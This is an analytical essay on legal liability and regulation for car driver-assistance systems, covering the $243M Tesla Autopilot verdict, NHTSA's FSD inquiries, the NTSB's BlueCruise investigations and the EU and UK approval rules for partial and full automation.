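A Miami jury considered an unusually well-documented crash. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts. On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S home on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He had bought the car partly because he thought its automation would help with his 100-mile drive from Boca Raton. Autopilot limited the speed to 45 mph, but McGee pressed the accelerator and was doing 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

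The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the parked Chevrolet and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact and gave only a visual alert. McGee admitted that if he had looked up, he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, which takes 11 seconds to cover at 62 mph.

In the three months before that day, the car had already locked McGee out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive to restore Autopilot, and drove on. Tesla recorded this but did not restrict him further. According to its manual, automated steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could switch it on where McGee did.

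Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the second, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Under both tests, courts judge the product by what was known when the company made it. The plaintiffs named three missing features: a block on using Autopilot outside suitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane.

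In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It awarded $42.6 million in compensatory damages against Tesla and another $200 million in punitive damages. The law firm WSHB, which defends companies, calls it the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the victims in earlier Autopilot trials had been inside the Tesla. Benavides Leon had not chosen the system and gained nothing from it, so this was a case of risk transfer.

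Tesla's defenders are strongest on what caused the crash and on the drawbacks of the missing features. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that McGee might have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot, and other drivers have run that stop sign in ordinary cars. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber filed with three other business groups, adds that nobody in 2019 expected a car to have the missing features, and that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused false braking. False braking is a fair objection to that feature, but it has much less force against the other two, because neither blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads nor watching the driver's eyes makes a car brake for nothing. Both were unusual in 2019, but a carmaker plainly could have built them, since GM had been selling Super Cruise with both since 2017.

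Even so, the block might not have saved Benavides Leon, because McGee would have been steering by hand on that road and might still have reached for the phone. The argument for the camera is stronger, provided the car also kept him locked out after his many warnings. Data logs cannot settle whether either measure would have prevented this crash, and making that judgement is part of a jury's job.

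The business groups also argue that large verdicts will deter carmakers from offering technology that saves lives. The argument has some merit, because a company may have to pay damages for the deaths its system causes but earns nothing for the deaths it prevents, except through the price of the car. If damages are high enough, the company may withdraw a system that does more good than harm. But the groups assume in their brief that Autopilot enhances safety, which the crash records do not establish. The plaintiffs also faulted Tesla for selling Autopilot without safeguards and did not ask for its withdrawal. A company can avoid most of this liability by adding safeguards.

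Judge Beth Bloom, who presided over the trial, upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce listed the case as pending in August. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked that court to overturn the verdict or at least to cut the punitive damages from $200 million to three times the compensation, about $128 million.

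### Errors that a driver may have no time to catch

The Autopilot investigation was mainly about drivers who had time to act and did not. NHTSA's inquiry into FSD running red lights and driving the wrong way is about errors that even an attentive driver might not be able to correct.

NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened the inquiry in October 2025, covering about 2.88 million cars. It lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed none. In some incidents, the car stopped at a red light and then drove into the junction while the light was still red. In others, it turned or changed lanes into oncoming traffic, at times with little notice. A driver whose car has stopped at a red light has no reason to expect it to pull out, and may have about a second to react. NHTSA is assessing whether drivers had enough warning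 and time to supervise safely.

Human drivers run red lights every day, and 58 incidents are very few for a system that covered billions of miles in 2025. A net-benefit inquiry would start by comparing the system's rate with that of human drivers. Under the defect test, NHTSA can ask whether a particular error recurs and whether Tesla could reasonably remove it. Several of the incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla has since acted on the problem there. The wider inquiry has moved more slowly, and in January 2026 Tesla asked NHTSA for more time because it still had 8,313 records to check by hand.

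A second NHTSA inquiry concerns poor visibility. FSD relies only on cameras, and Tesla added software to detect when glare, dust or similar conditions degrade their images. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one fatal, in which this software failed to detect the problem or warned the driver too late. In the crashes investigators reviewed, FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry, which covers 3.2 million cars, to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall request.

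The same document bears on Tesla's crash statistics. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, but Tesla did not file its federal report until the following June, and it began work on an update to the warning software the day after filing it. The company told investigators that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD on. NHTSA believes that this could have led to under-reporting during part of the period. If the same problem affected the data behind Tesla's published rates, FSD would look safer than it is, because some of its crashes would be missing from the comparison. Tesla also estimated that its update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

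NHTSA has a third inquiry open into how Tesla reports crashes, Electrek adds.

### What one crash can reveal

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency separate from NHTSA, investigates individual crashes to find their causes. It can recommend changes but cannot order a recall, and American law bars people from using its conclusions in lawsuits for damages. In early 2024 it began investigating two crashes in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, hit stationary cars on motorways at night. The first, in San Antonio, killed one person, and the second, in Philadelphia, killed two.

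Such crashes can reveal design choices that crash rates would not. NHTSA found in its own inquiry into BlueCruise that Ford had designed the system to ignore stationary objects detected at long range when the car was travelling at 62 mph or more, in order to avoid needless braking. Ford thus accepted a greater risk of missing lorries in exchange for less false braking, at the speeds where a missed vehicle is most deadly. Its reasoning may have been sound if a driver would nearly always see the car ahead, but it looks much weaker at night with the driver's hands off the wheel.

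The driver's state is harder to establish. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with driving under the influence, for which there are blood tests. Investigators have no equivalent test for sleepiness, but they can reconstruct how long someone had been awake, and a camera in the car may have recorded closed eyes.

When records are thinner, a single crash reveals very little. In August 2026 a Tesla Model Y in New Jersey crossed a highway median, hit a tree and struck an oncoming car, killing its driver. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, found a federal report in which Tesla had marked its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". The system might have steered off the road, the driver might have switched off the steering by accident, or the car might have lost grip. All three happened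 in the earlier Autopilot crashes, and each calls for a different remedy. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe three more fatal crashes for which federal filings list Tesla's driver assistance as engaged. The public records of these crashes are also redacted. These reports are a good reason to investigate and to publish the accounts, but they cannot show that the system caused the deaths.

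Even a complete investigation of every crash cannot show whether a system reduces crashes overall, because investigators never see the crashes it prevents. Suppose 100 sleepy drivers use lane centring, and all of them would have drifted off the road without it. The system keeps 90 of them safe, and the other ten run into a stopped vehicle that neither they nor the car noticed. Investigators would have ten files on drivers who relied on automation while half asleep, and none on the 90. Even if every file were accurate, together they would wrongly suggest that the system should not be sold, though they would be very useful for deciding how to improve it.

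### Approval before sale in Europe and Britain

European authorities judge a system before anyone can buy it. Under type approval, a national authority tests a model against common rules, and the other European Union members accept its certificate. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, sets these rules for "driver control assistance systems", its term for partial automation. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged, escalate its warnings quickly if not, and bring itself to a stop if the driver stays unresponsive. The carmaker must also monitor the system after sale and report dangerous events. Europe therefore requires for sale much of what NHTSA obtained from Tesla through a recall after more than two years of investigation.

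Checking requirements in advance makes basic safeguards more likely to be present from the start, but it can delay a system that would have saved lives. The checks do not estimate lives saved or lost, and a system could meet every requirement and still increase crashes by making drivers complacent. The reporting duty is important because it gives authorities some chance of noticing such an increase.

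Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation lets a national authority approve technology that existing rules do not allow if the maker shows that it is at least as safe as those rules would have ensured. The approval at first covers only that country, though others may accept it while the European Commission decides. Tesla used this route to seek approval for FSD from RDW, the Dutch authority. FSD must therefore be compared with a car that follows the existing rules, which is harder to beat than the average car on the road. Tesla's comparison with its own manually driven cars is closer to this standard than its comparison with the US average, but it still does not test FSD against a system built to Regulation 171.

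For cars that need no supervision, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim to make the cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make road safety better with them than without them. The second aim is nearly the same as the net-benefit standard. The first is stricter, because actual drivers are sometimes drunk, tired or on the phone.

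Goodall gives crash rates of 20.2 per million miles for average drivers and 13.5 for careful ones. A self-driving car that had 16 crashes per million miles would prevent about a fifth of crashes if it replaced average drivers, but it would still be less safe than a careful and competent driver. If the government strictly applied its aim that self-driving cars be as safe as careful and competent drivers, that car would stay off British roads until it improved, and people would go on having the crashes it could have prevented.

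The British test does not apply to partial automation. Once the government authorises a car as self-driving, the company behind it is responsible for how it drives, and the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the system is on. With lane centring and adaptive cruise control, the driver remains liable for everything the car does, including errors that leave no time to react.
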